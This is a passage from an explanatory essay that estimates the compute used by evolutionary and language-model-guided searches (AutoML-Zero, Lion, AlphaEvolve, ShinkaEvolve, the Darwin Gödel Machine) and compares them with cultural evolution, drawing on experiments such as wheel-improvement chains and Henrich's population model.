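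Evolution clearly beat random search in the AmoebaNet experiments, which seems to conflict with this result. But those experiments gave every random design the same amount of training, so much of the compute went to bad ones. Li and Talwalkar's random search stopped training bad designs early, so it could test many more for the same compute. Part of a search method's apparent advantage can come from comparing it with a baseline that wastes compute.

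They also tested random search with weight sharing, the technique behind ENAS. One large network contains every candidate design, and all the candidates share its weights. Researchers train the large network once and can then score a candidate without training it separately. With weight sharing, random search set a record on the word-prediction test and came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10.

DARTS combines weight sharing with gradients. It gives each connection a weighted mixture of all the possible operations rather than choosing one. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture during training, and the strongest operations at the end become the design. Early searches had needed thousands of chip-days. Li and Talwalkar report that sharing and reuse cut the compute by one to three orders of magnitude, and that weight sharing brought it down to roughly the amount needed to train a single network. The scores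 are less reliable, however, and So and colleagues thought that the faster methods gave slightly worse designs.

Random search can only do this well if good designs are common. They were common because people had built the search spaces from parts that already worked, such as convolutions, which apply the same small filter across a whole picture. Similarly, in BFF, slightly better odds for the useful symbols made random draws 300 times as efficient at finding self-copying programs. The human contribution is hard to remove entirely. Even the 2017 search, which started from a single layer, used mutations that the researchers chose because they resembled changes a human designer might make.

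### AutoML-Zero: starting from arithmetic

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove as much of that contribution as possible. They evolved whole learning algorithms, written as programs. Each program has one part that sets up the memory, one that makes a prediction and one that learns from the correct answer, and all three start empty. The available instructions are 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level, with no derivatives or ready-made neural network layers.

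Good programs are rare in this space. Even when the task was to fit a linear relationship and programs could use only the instructions needed for it, only about one random program in 10^7 matched a standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that task. On harder tasks, where good programs were as rare as one in 10^12, its advantage was much larger.

One experiment used data labelled by a small neural network with hidden, random weights. When the researchers scored programs on only one such network, evolution produced a program with that network's weights built in. When they scored programs on 100 networks with different weights, no fixed set of weights could fit them all, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a network. Random search found no solution. The researchers had supplied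 only the operations that such a network needs, which made the discovery easier.

They then allowed a much wider choice of operations and used real pictures, each reduced to a few numbers. Evolution produced a program that beat a simple hand-designed network in 13 of 20 experiments. On full-size pictures from pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the best evolved program scored 84.1 per cent and the hand-designed network 82.2. The evolved program included several known techniques that the search had rediscovered, such as adding noise to the input, rescaling gradients to a fixed length and combining weights from different stages of training.

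Some of the methods evolution found also suited the problem. When the researchers allowed little time for training, evolution found a way to gradually shrink the learning steps in 30 of 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 with ample time. This is good evidence that selection was responding to the task and not just finding tricks by chance.

Each experiment ran 10,000 processes for five days. Each process could check 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so an experiment could check roughly 10^13 programs, similar to the 3 × 10^13 cells it took for citrate use to evolve. If each process performed 10^10 FLOP/s, an experiment used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a run of the 2017 search.

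But the programs were far from the best human work. The hand-designed network they beat had only two layers, and the search space could not express convolutions, which good image classifiers of the time relied on. People also had to untangle the evolved code before using it on new tasks.

### Lion: a search that produced something people use

A later Google project got a practical result by narrowing the search to optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in a network's weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started every program in the population as AdamW, the most common optimiser, and let evolution modify it with 45 mathematical functions. Each test trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip.

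The result is an optimiser called Lion. It keeps a running average *m* of past gradients, and updates a weight *x* with current gradient *g* as follows:

1. *u* = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)
2. *x* ← *x* − *η*(*u* + *λx*)
3. *m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Here *η* is the step size and *λ* sets how strongly the weights shrink towards zero. The sign function keeps only the direction of each update, so apart from that shrinkage, every weight moves by the same amount at each step. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two.

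Random search tested more than two million programs, while each evolutionary search tested only 20,000 to 30,000 distinct ones, but the best random program was still much worse than AdamW. Good optimisers were rare in this space, unlike good designs in the spaces that Li and Talwalkar studied.

The main difficulty was that programs that did well on small models did not always do well on large ones. In half of 50 runs, programs soon improved on the small tests but got worse on a task about 500 times larger. The researchers therefore tested the best programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and kept only those that still beat the baseline. They also simplified the final program by hand, removing several functions that made no difference.

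Lion cut the compute for training some image models by up to five times, and Google used it in its search advertising system. The gains were less certain for language. On a dataset of 1.6 trillion words and word pieces, models trained with Lion predicted text no better during training than those trained with the standard optimiser, though the finished models did slightly better on other tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley*, a 2026 survey of optimisers, still treats it as an open question whether those discovered on small tasks work at full scale.

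### DiscoRL: gradients in place of mutation

DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, uses gradients instead of mutation to search for reinforcement learning rules, which determine how an agent learns from rewards. The rule is a neural network that takes in what an agent has done and predicted, and calculates how the agent should change. The researchers train many agents with this rule, then use the gradients to find which changes to the rule would have made the agents score higher.

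The resulting rule beat every existing rule on a standard set of Atari video games, and also did well in games that were not used in the search. It is among the strongest evidence that a machine can find a better learning algorithm than people have found. DiscoRL searches without understanding, but the search is not blind, because gradients guide every change to the rule. The rule is harder for people to read than Lion's three lines.

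### What does each test cost?

The table compares four of the evolutionary searches. The AmoebaNet figures assume that its chips ran at their peak of about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so they are upper limits. The Lion figures assume that its chips ran for a total of 3,000 chip-days at the speed Patterson and colleagues measured for the same type of chip.

| Search | Starting point | Candidates | Total FLOP | FLOP per candidate |
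|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet | Random designs in a human frame | 20,000 | Up to 1.4 × 10^21 | Up to 7 × 10^16 |
| Evolved Transformer | The Transformer | 15,000 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^17 |
| AutoML-Zero | Empty programs | About 10^13 | About 4 × 10^19 | About 4 × 10^6 |
| Lion | AdamW | About 200,000 | About 6 × 10^21 | About 3 × 10^16 |

AutoML-Zero could start from nothing because each of its tests took about ten billion times less compute than a test in the other searches. The searches with compute-heavy tests could try far fewer candidates, so they relied on a good starting point or a space full of good designs. Blind mutation has worked in both kinds of search, but none of these searches started from nothing with compute-heavy tests.

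That combination would quickly require too much compute. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so testing 20,000 candidates at that scale would take 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Small tests use less compute, but they can select programs that fail on larger models, as happened in the Lion runs. The other way to save compute is to test fewer bad candidates. Some researchers have tried to do this by having language models propose the changes, as in *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026).

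## How much cheaper is evolutionary search when a language model proposes the changes?

A random mutation to a working program usually breaks it. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of human-written code, so the changes it proposes are usually valid code and sometimes good ideas. Researchers have therefore built evolutionary searches that keep the population, the tests and the selection, but replace random mutation with a language model. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Evolution through Large Models (2022) as an early example.

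When a language model proposes the changes, evolutionary search is no longer blind, because the model tends to choose ones that resemble what has worked before. It is less clear whether the search still works without understanding. In an illustration of AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system, the model replaces one optimiser with AdamW, and the explanation given is that AdamW is generally better. People learned this through experiments and wrote it down, so some of the understanding used in the search comes from them.

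### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the system, which they built at Google DeepMind. A run goes like this:

1. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that scores any version of the program automatically.
2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent and several other programs from an archive of earlier attempts. It puts them in a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the user has provided.
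3. A language model replies with edits to the parent, each giving a block of code to find and the code to put in its place. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies many suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
5. The new program and its score go into the archive, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones. The loop then returns to step 2.

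One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, in 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers and was the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The system found it by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent.

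Google also uses some of the results. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity on average. Another rule, for dividing up large matrix multiplications, gave a 23 per cent speedup to a calculation used in training Gemini and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a small case of AI speeding up its own development. In 2026 Google opened AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, as Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius announced.

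### From a million candidates to 150

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed far more attempts. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The goal is to choose as many points as possible, from all those whose *n* coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, without any three in a line. FunSearch evolved a short function that ranks the points, and a fixed program then added them in that order, skipping any that completed a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

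The results took on the order of a million samples from the language model, and only 4 of 140 runs found the 512 points. If every run used a million samples, that is about 35 million samples per success.

Reading the evolved code then made the search more effective. On a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed a symmetry in the program that produced this bound. Restricting the search to symmetric solutions raised the bound to 2.2202, which accounts for most of the total gain.

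At the other extreme, Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve tested only 150 programs in its search for a way to pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025, *ShinkaEvolve*). It reached 2.63598, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 and the earlier record of 2.634. It saves tests by rejecting near-copies of earlier programs, favouring good parents that have few offspring, and relying more on whichever language models have recently produced improvements.

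*ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that ShinkaEvolve's checker allowed overlaps of up to 10^−7, while AlphaEvolve's allowed none. This tolerance can't explain the new record, which improved the sum of the radii by 0.00012. Shrinking each of the 26 radii by 10^−7 would remove the overlaps and lower the sum by less than 0.000003.

The human hints are a better reason for caution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reproduces the prompt, which gives the score to beat and suggests placing circles at corners and edges and using an optimisation method called SLSQP. The winning program did both. ShinkaEvolve reached its record in all three runs with the hints and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to measure how much the hints helped, but the success with the minimal prompt shows that they were not essential.

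| System | Problem | Candidates per run | Result | Human help besides the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Cap sets in eight dimensions | About 10^6 | Record in 4 of 140 runs | Most of the program |
| AlphaEvolve | Circle packing | Typically thousands | 2.63586 | Starting program, advice on framing the problem |
| ShinkaEvolve | Circle packing | 150 | 2.63598 | Starting program, expert hints |

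Only the last two rows concern the same problem, and they suggest a saving of one order of magnitude or more. Neither row gives the number of random mutations the problem would have taken. The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from FunSearch. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) reports that FunSearch's developers could not find the same solutions to the related problem with genetic algorithms that used random mutation. This result shows an advantage but doesn't provide a ratio.

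### What does a proposal cost?

Testing fewer candidates does not always reduce total compute, because generating a proposal with a language model takes far more compute than generating a random mutation. Suppose a model uses 10^11 weights, performs two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and reads and writes a total of 15,000 tokens per proposal. One proposal then takes 3 × 10^15 FLOP.

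If a proposal takes *v* FLOP and a test takes *t*, a search with *n* candidates takes *n*(*v* + *t*). For random mutation *v* is almost zero. The language model therefore saves compute only if it reduces the number of candidates by a factor of more than

1 + *v*/*t*.

AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning algorithms from empty programs, used only about 4 × 10^6 FLOP per test, so a language model would have to cut the number of candidates by a factor of nearly a billion to break even. The search that produced the Lion optimiser used about 3 × 10^16 FLOP per test. Using a language model there would add 10 per cent to *v* + *t*, which testing a tenth fewer candidates would roughly offset. Language-model proposals are therefore most useful where tests take a lot of compute. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run cost about $12.

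These figures exclude training the language model. GPT-3's training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as 100 million of these proposals. Someone who rents a model pays for only a small share of its training. But any estimate of what the whole search for a solution took should include the training, as well as the work of the people who wrote the code and papers the model was trained on.

### Is it the model or the selection?

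In circle packing, the choice of model seems to matter much more than evolution. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) reports that ShinkaEvolve reached only 2.23 to 2.26 with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Gideoni and colleagues asked a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for many independent programs without any evolution, and the best one scored 2.632. The comparison is rough because the budgets may have differed, but the better model added about 0.37 and evolution added only 0.004 more. That 0.004 was still needed to beat the record of 2.634 that people had already set.

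Gideoni and colleagues compared the methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A second simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. It shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, so it has inheritance but no selection until someone picks the best program at the end. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have affected some of these results.

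Other experiments suggest that selection matters more. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when it kept returning to the starting program instead of building on later ones, and that it also did worse with only a small language model. Lange and colleagues got their worst results on circle packing when they always used the original program as the parent. Always using the best program so far worked well at first but soon stalled. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared evolution with repeated prompting for writing programs that control mobile networks, giving each method 64 proposals from the same model. Evolution kept finding improvements, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals.

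One likely reason for the disagreement is that the versions of AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve without evolution had to keep editing the same poor program. Gideoni and colleagues let the model write a complete new program each time, which is a fairer test of what it can do alone. The ranking of methods can also depend on the budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of fresh starts and the number of rounds after each start. On one task, the method that did worst with one start did best with forty. Few developers make such comparisons. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve their own code or settings, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

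A language model's knowledge can also limit a search. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) found that giving the model less control over what to change in a neural architecture search slowed the early gains but led to better designs later, because the search was less tied to the changes the model tends to propose.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

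The system evolves a coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools and instructions for working on software. The language model itself never changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. Another language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, which the parent then adds by editing its own code. This lets the search use the details of a failure, which natural selection cannot do. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more and stays in the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

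The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The best Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, so part of its gain did not carry over to the full set. The SWE-bench improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19 per cent of tasks with the original agent and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one.

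The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so 80 such tests would have cost about $28,000. Testing must therefore account for most of the cost, even though weak agents got only a shorter test.

Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their parents, much as some routes to EQU in Avida went through harmful mutations. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a greedy version of the search reached only 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench. Versions that kept only the latest agent, or had the original agent do all the editing, also did worse than the full system. But each of those two versions cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system.

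### Stronger successors

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changed how the search chooses parents by judging each agent on how well its descendants do (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept that method and gave the agent more evidence for each edit. The agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, which helps to separate a general weakness from a one-off mistake. It can also compare its attempt at a task with another agent's.

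Both systems started from the same agent, used the same language model, and got 24 edits and 200 task attempts:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |

The Mendel version's lead on the 60-task SWE-bench subset is only three tasks. Its Polyglot lead is much larger, and it shrank or disappeared when Liu and colleagues removed either kind of comparison, leaving scores of 79.7 and 74.6 per cent. They had few repeated runs, however. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists published scores for the whole family, but these come from different language models, so they don't show which search is best.

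The number of tests fell sharply. If 60 tasks cost $350, the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 would pay for about 3,800 attempts, 19 times as many as the Mendel version used. Each test still takes a lot of compute. The Polyglot run used eight Nvidia H100 chips for 40 hours. If each chip ran at 10^15 FLOP/s, that is at most about 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 5 × 10^19 FLOP for each new agent, over a thousand times as much as for a candidate in the Lion search.

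The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also change its procedure for making modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*.

### Who writes the test?

All these searches need an automatic test, so Novikov and colleagues excluded problems that require experiments by hand. The test must also take little enough compute to run on every candidate. FunSearch needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours per candidate because it needs only thousands of candidates. The test also has to give partial credit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because they had no good way to score an unfinished proof.

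How people set up a problem can matter more than which search method they use. On one of the nine mathematical problems, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482. People had to do this rewriting, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that such work can take longer than the search. The experts it followed spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

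## How much faster than genes does culture search?

The techniques that language models draw on came from cumulative cultural evolution, in which people copy what others do, change it by accident or on purpose, and keep the versions that seem to work. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* defines the process by its results, which are technologies and practices that no one person could have created.

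Natural selection and culture both search by trying variants and keeping some, but culture has several advantages. An antelope hunter can't pass on her skill in her DNA, but she can teach it to a neighbour's son. She can change her methods on purpose instead of waiting for a random mutation. She can usually drop a bad method after an afternoon, whereas natural selection removes a bad gene only when its carriers die early or have fewer children.

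Copying can also be very fast. If everyone who knows a better way to fix a point to a spear teaches one more person each month, one inventor's method reaches a population of 10,000 in 14 months. A human gene with the same advantage as the aphids' escape reflex would take 97 generations, or about 2,400 years, to go from rare to nearly universal.

### How many lifetimes did culture have?

PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have been born since modern humans appeared around 190,000 BCE. The earlier figure of 10^35 FLOP for all human brains assumed a similar number, 100 billion people, each living to 32.

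The figure is an upper limit, because many people died much younger. PRB thinks that life expectancy at birth was only about 10 years for most of history. Its table makes a better estimate possible. Dividing the births in each period by the birth rate gives the number of years that people lived, and at Cotra's rate each year of brain activity takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. (The last row uses average population instead, because birth rates changed quickly after 1900.)

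| Period | Births | Years lived | Neural computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 to 8000 BCE | 9 billion | 1.1 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^33 FLOP |
| 8000 BCE to 1 CE | 46 billion | 5.8 × 10^11 | 1.8 × 10^34 FLOP |
| 1 to 1650 | 39 billion | 6.6 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^34 FLOP |
| 1650 to 1900 | 10 billion | 2.4 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^33 FLOP |
| 1900 to 2022 | 13 billion | 4.7 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^34 FLOP |

The total is about 6 × 10^34 FLOP. The early populations are guesses, and PRB says its method may undercount births. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* calls 117 billion far too small. But doubling the number of people would add only 0.3 orders of magnitude to the total. The table also leaves out earlier human species, which made stone tools long before 190,000 BCE.

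Very little of this computation went into invention. People spent most of their time asleep, looking after children or doing routine work. If they spent one hour in a thousand trying to improve something, invention took about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. That fraction is only an illustration, and it excludes everyday use, which is how people learned whether an invention worked.

Culture also gets many more trials than natural selection from the same amount of computation, because natural selection gets only one trial from a whole life. If each person tried one small variation a week, people made about 10^14 trials in total, each using a week of brain activity, or 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

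### How fast do tools change?

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. The artefacts, mostly North American, included stone points, pots, clay pipes and houses. Perreault used only simple measurements, such as the length of a point or the thickness of a pot's wall, and expressed every rate in darwins:

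rate = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*.

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average measurements at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. For example, if the average spear point in a region grows from 30 to 33 millimetres in a century, the rate is about 950 darwins.

The average was 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but these averages are misleading because measured rates depend on the interval. Over a long period, increases and decreases partly cancel, so change looks slower. This also helps explain why technology seems to change faster in recent periods, which archaeologists can divide into shorter intervals. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared them at the same interval:

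| Interval | Typical change in artefacts | Typical change in animals | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | About 1% | About 1% | 1 |
| One year | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% | 5.7 |

A factor of 5.7 is surprisingly small, but many of the animals had short lives. Darwin's finches, for instance, change measurably from year to year. Perreault also calculated change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years and leaving out fossils. The fitted equation implies that artefacts changed 35 to 40 times as much per generation as animals did. Culture therefore changes much faster than genes in a species that lives as long as ours.

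These figures measure change, which isn't the same as improvement. A pot's wall can get thicker for a century without the pot getting better. The method also can't measure the invention of pottery, because there is no earlier pot to compare. Perreault adds that the archaeological sample may miss the fastest changes, since it is hard to tell a rapid change in style from the arrival of new people. Some traditions hardly changed, and Japanese swordsmiths, for example, followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

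### Do people need to understand what they improve?

Maxime Derex and three co-authors published the best-known test of this in 2019. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a post about a later replication, describes the design. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five.

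The average speed rose from 124 metres an hour at the end of the first student's turn to 146 at the end of the fifth's, close to the maximum of 154. But later students were no better at predicting which of two wheels would be faster, and both the first and last generations got about 4.5 out of 10 questions right. In a second set of chains, students also passed on written theories, which did not make the wheels faster. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where the centre of mass starts. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors tended to understand that factor better and the other worse.

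A team in Lyon noticed that the test let students answer that the two wheels would be equally fast, which was always wrong. The team built a copy of the wheel and wrote two new tests without that option. In its experiment, understanding rose along with speed. The flaw in the original test could make a small improvement harder to detect, but it would not necessarily hide a large one, since it affected every generation.

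Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people. Wheel speed rose again, and the written theories improved over the first four generations. People who wrote better theories also tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed, so they concluded that the test was flawed, because people had practised building wheels, not comparing them. They also doubt that an on-screen task done by students who have learned some physics can show how people developed technology in the Stone Age.

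Even if understanding and speed rise together, speed might not depend on understanding. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, tested this more directly with 900 people, again in chains of five. They compared three versions of the task:

1. People adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll.
2. People adjusted four sliders, without knowing that these stood for a wheel. The same settings earned the same money as in the first version.
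3. People adjusted four sliders, but each setting had a randomly assigned payoff, so there was no pattern to learn.

Payoffs rose over the generations in all three versions, even the one with no pattern. People did better when there was a pattern, but those who could see the wheel did no better than those who saw only sliders. In the first experiment, some of the advantage came from a habit of setting all the weights at equal distances, which happened to work well. Saral and colleagues removed that advantage in a second experiment and got similar results, although the pattern helped mainly in the first three generations.

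Culture can improve things by keeping lucky finds, but this works poorly in a large search space. The task had 20,736 possible settings, and each chain had only 25 attempts. With random payoffs, a chain had at most a 22 per cent chance of finding a setting in the best 1 per cent. The people who saw only sliders did better by noticing which changes raised the payoff, without knowing why. This is more like following a slope than having a theory, and it fits the definition of understanding-free search.

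Skilled toolmakers also work with incomplete theories. Saral and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that bow-makers among the Hadza, who hunt in Tanzania, have a limited understanding of what makes a bow efficient. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of manioc, a root that can cause cyanide poisoning unless it is processed carefully. People follow the steps without knowing what each one does. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* objects that such knowledge may fail when conditions change. If the usual materials run out, someone who knows why a technique works has a better chance of adapting it.

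### How does a population keep a good idea?

A discovery is useful to later generations only if people copy it, and better methods are often harder to copy. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues) studied this with 3,450 people. Each person had to put six pictures into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, using as few comparisons as possible. There were 20 populations, each lasting 12 generations. People could see how well members of the previous generation had done before choosing whom to learn from, but only in half of the populations.

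Two methods were much more common than the rest. Selection sort goes through all 15 possible pairs in a fixed order, so it is easy to learn. Gnome sort compares neighbouring pictures and uses each result to decide what to compare next. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but people found it harder to describe and copy. Selection sort came to dominate nine of ten populations when people couldn't see who had done well, but gnome sort dominated eight of ten when they could.

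Gnome sort was still hard to learn when people could choose successful teachers, and most people who learned from a high performer did not become one. But choosing successful teachers led more people to try to copy the better method, and enough of them succeeded to keep it in use. The experiment is better evidence about preserving ideas than about finding them, because 13 per cent of people working alone had discovered gnome sort.

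Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that small populations may be unable to keep difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most fall short. The average change in skill per generation is

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577),

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* measures how far a typical learner falls short and *β* how much learners vary. A larger population is more likely to include someone who matches or beats the expert. Skill declines if *N* is less than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α* is seven times *β*, the population needs about 600 learners. For a harder skill, with *α* nine times *β*, it needs about 4,500.

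Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia. He argued that its people lost a series of valuable skills over about 8,000 years because their population was too small. *Model 9*, a tutorial on the model, gives the example of fishhooks, which a community with few skilled makers can easily forget how to make and is unlikely to reinvent.

Critics dispute the Tasmanian evidence. According to a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians did lose simple bone tools, but they made more complex things, including canoes, clothes and stone tools. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports that other critics have found small populations with very complex technology. Henrich (2006) later explained that "skill" in the model includes knowledge.

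Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But when people made paper planes in an experiment, the designs improved over the generations only if each person saw just one earlier plane. Those who saw two or four may have had too much to remember.

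The model's main result largely held when *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) tested it under more cautious assumptions about learning. But *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less under a different definition of complexity.

If Henrich is even partly right, total FLOP is a poor measure of what culture can find. A hundred isolated groups of 100 people perform as much neural computation as one connected population of 10,000, but may be unable to keep the same skills. Adding people also brings diminishing returns in his model, because each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount, 2.3*β*, to the gain per generation.

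### Better brains or more knowledge?

People can do far more than chimpanzees, and researchers disagree about whether this is mainly because of better brains or accumulated knowledge. Henrich thinks knowledge matters more. He points out that European explorers starved in places where local people lived well, which shows that a clever person can't quickly replace skills that took generations to develop. He also cites tests in which two-year-olds were about as good as chimpanzees at most problems involving space, quantity and causes, but far better at learning from others. These tests are weaker evidence, because a two-year-old's brain is far from fully developed.

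Robin Hanson took a similar position in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, arguing that humans pulled ahead because they could copy one another reliably, and that later progress came from many small innovations by many people. The AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that evolution hardly selected for the ability to develop technology before humans appeared. Chimpanzees may therefore be bad at it because of this weak selection rather than because their brains are too small.

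Yudkowsky thinks the brain matters most, because culture is useless to an animal that can't absorb it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk or read. On this view, a few million years of changes to the brain produced an enormous gain in general ability, and culture is one of the results.

Culture explains nearly all the difference between what people can do today and what they could do in 8000 BCE, because brains have changed very little since then. About 108 billion of the 117 billion people ever born were born after that date, so most of the cultural search happened after the genetic search for a human brain was essentially over.

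The difference in ability between people and chimpanzees is harder to split into genetic and cultural parts. A chimpanzee surrounded by human culture learns little of it, and a person who inherited no culture would achieve little alone. If ability depends on brains multiplied by knowledge, neither accounts for a definite share of the difference.

### What did the genetic search pay for?

The human line has used at most about 2 × 10^35 FLOP of neural computation since its split from chimpanzees, and the views differ on what that computation achieved. If Henrich and Hanson are right, it mainly produced an ape that could copy well enough for knowledge to accumulate, and a second, cultural search produced mathematics, metalworking and science using up to 10^35 FLOP. Counting only the genetic search would then leave out much of what it took to produce a capable modern adult. The two amounts partly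 overlap, because early humans' lives contributed to both searches.

If Yudkowsky is right, the genetic search produced a general problem-solving ability that made the cultural search efficient. People needed relatively few trials because they could often tell which ideas were worth trying. The compute used by culture would then be weak evidence of how much a more intelligent mind would need to make the same discoveries, since it might need far fewer trials.

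If evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability, as Christiano argues, a search aimed directly at that ability might need much less compute than evolution used. But this assumes that a developer can test for the ability before it is fully formed. Natural selection had no such test, and the wheel experiments avoided the problem by giving people a clear score after every attempt.

None of this noticeably changes the total for all animals, but it matters for the step from apes to modern people. On the cultural view, a learner with access to human knowledge, such as an AI model trained on human text, can skip most of the second search.

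## How does evolution's total compare with the compute used to train AI?

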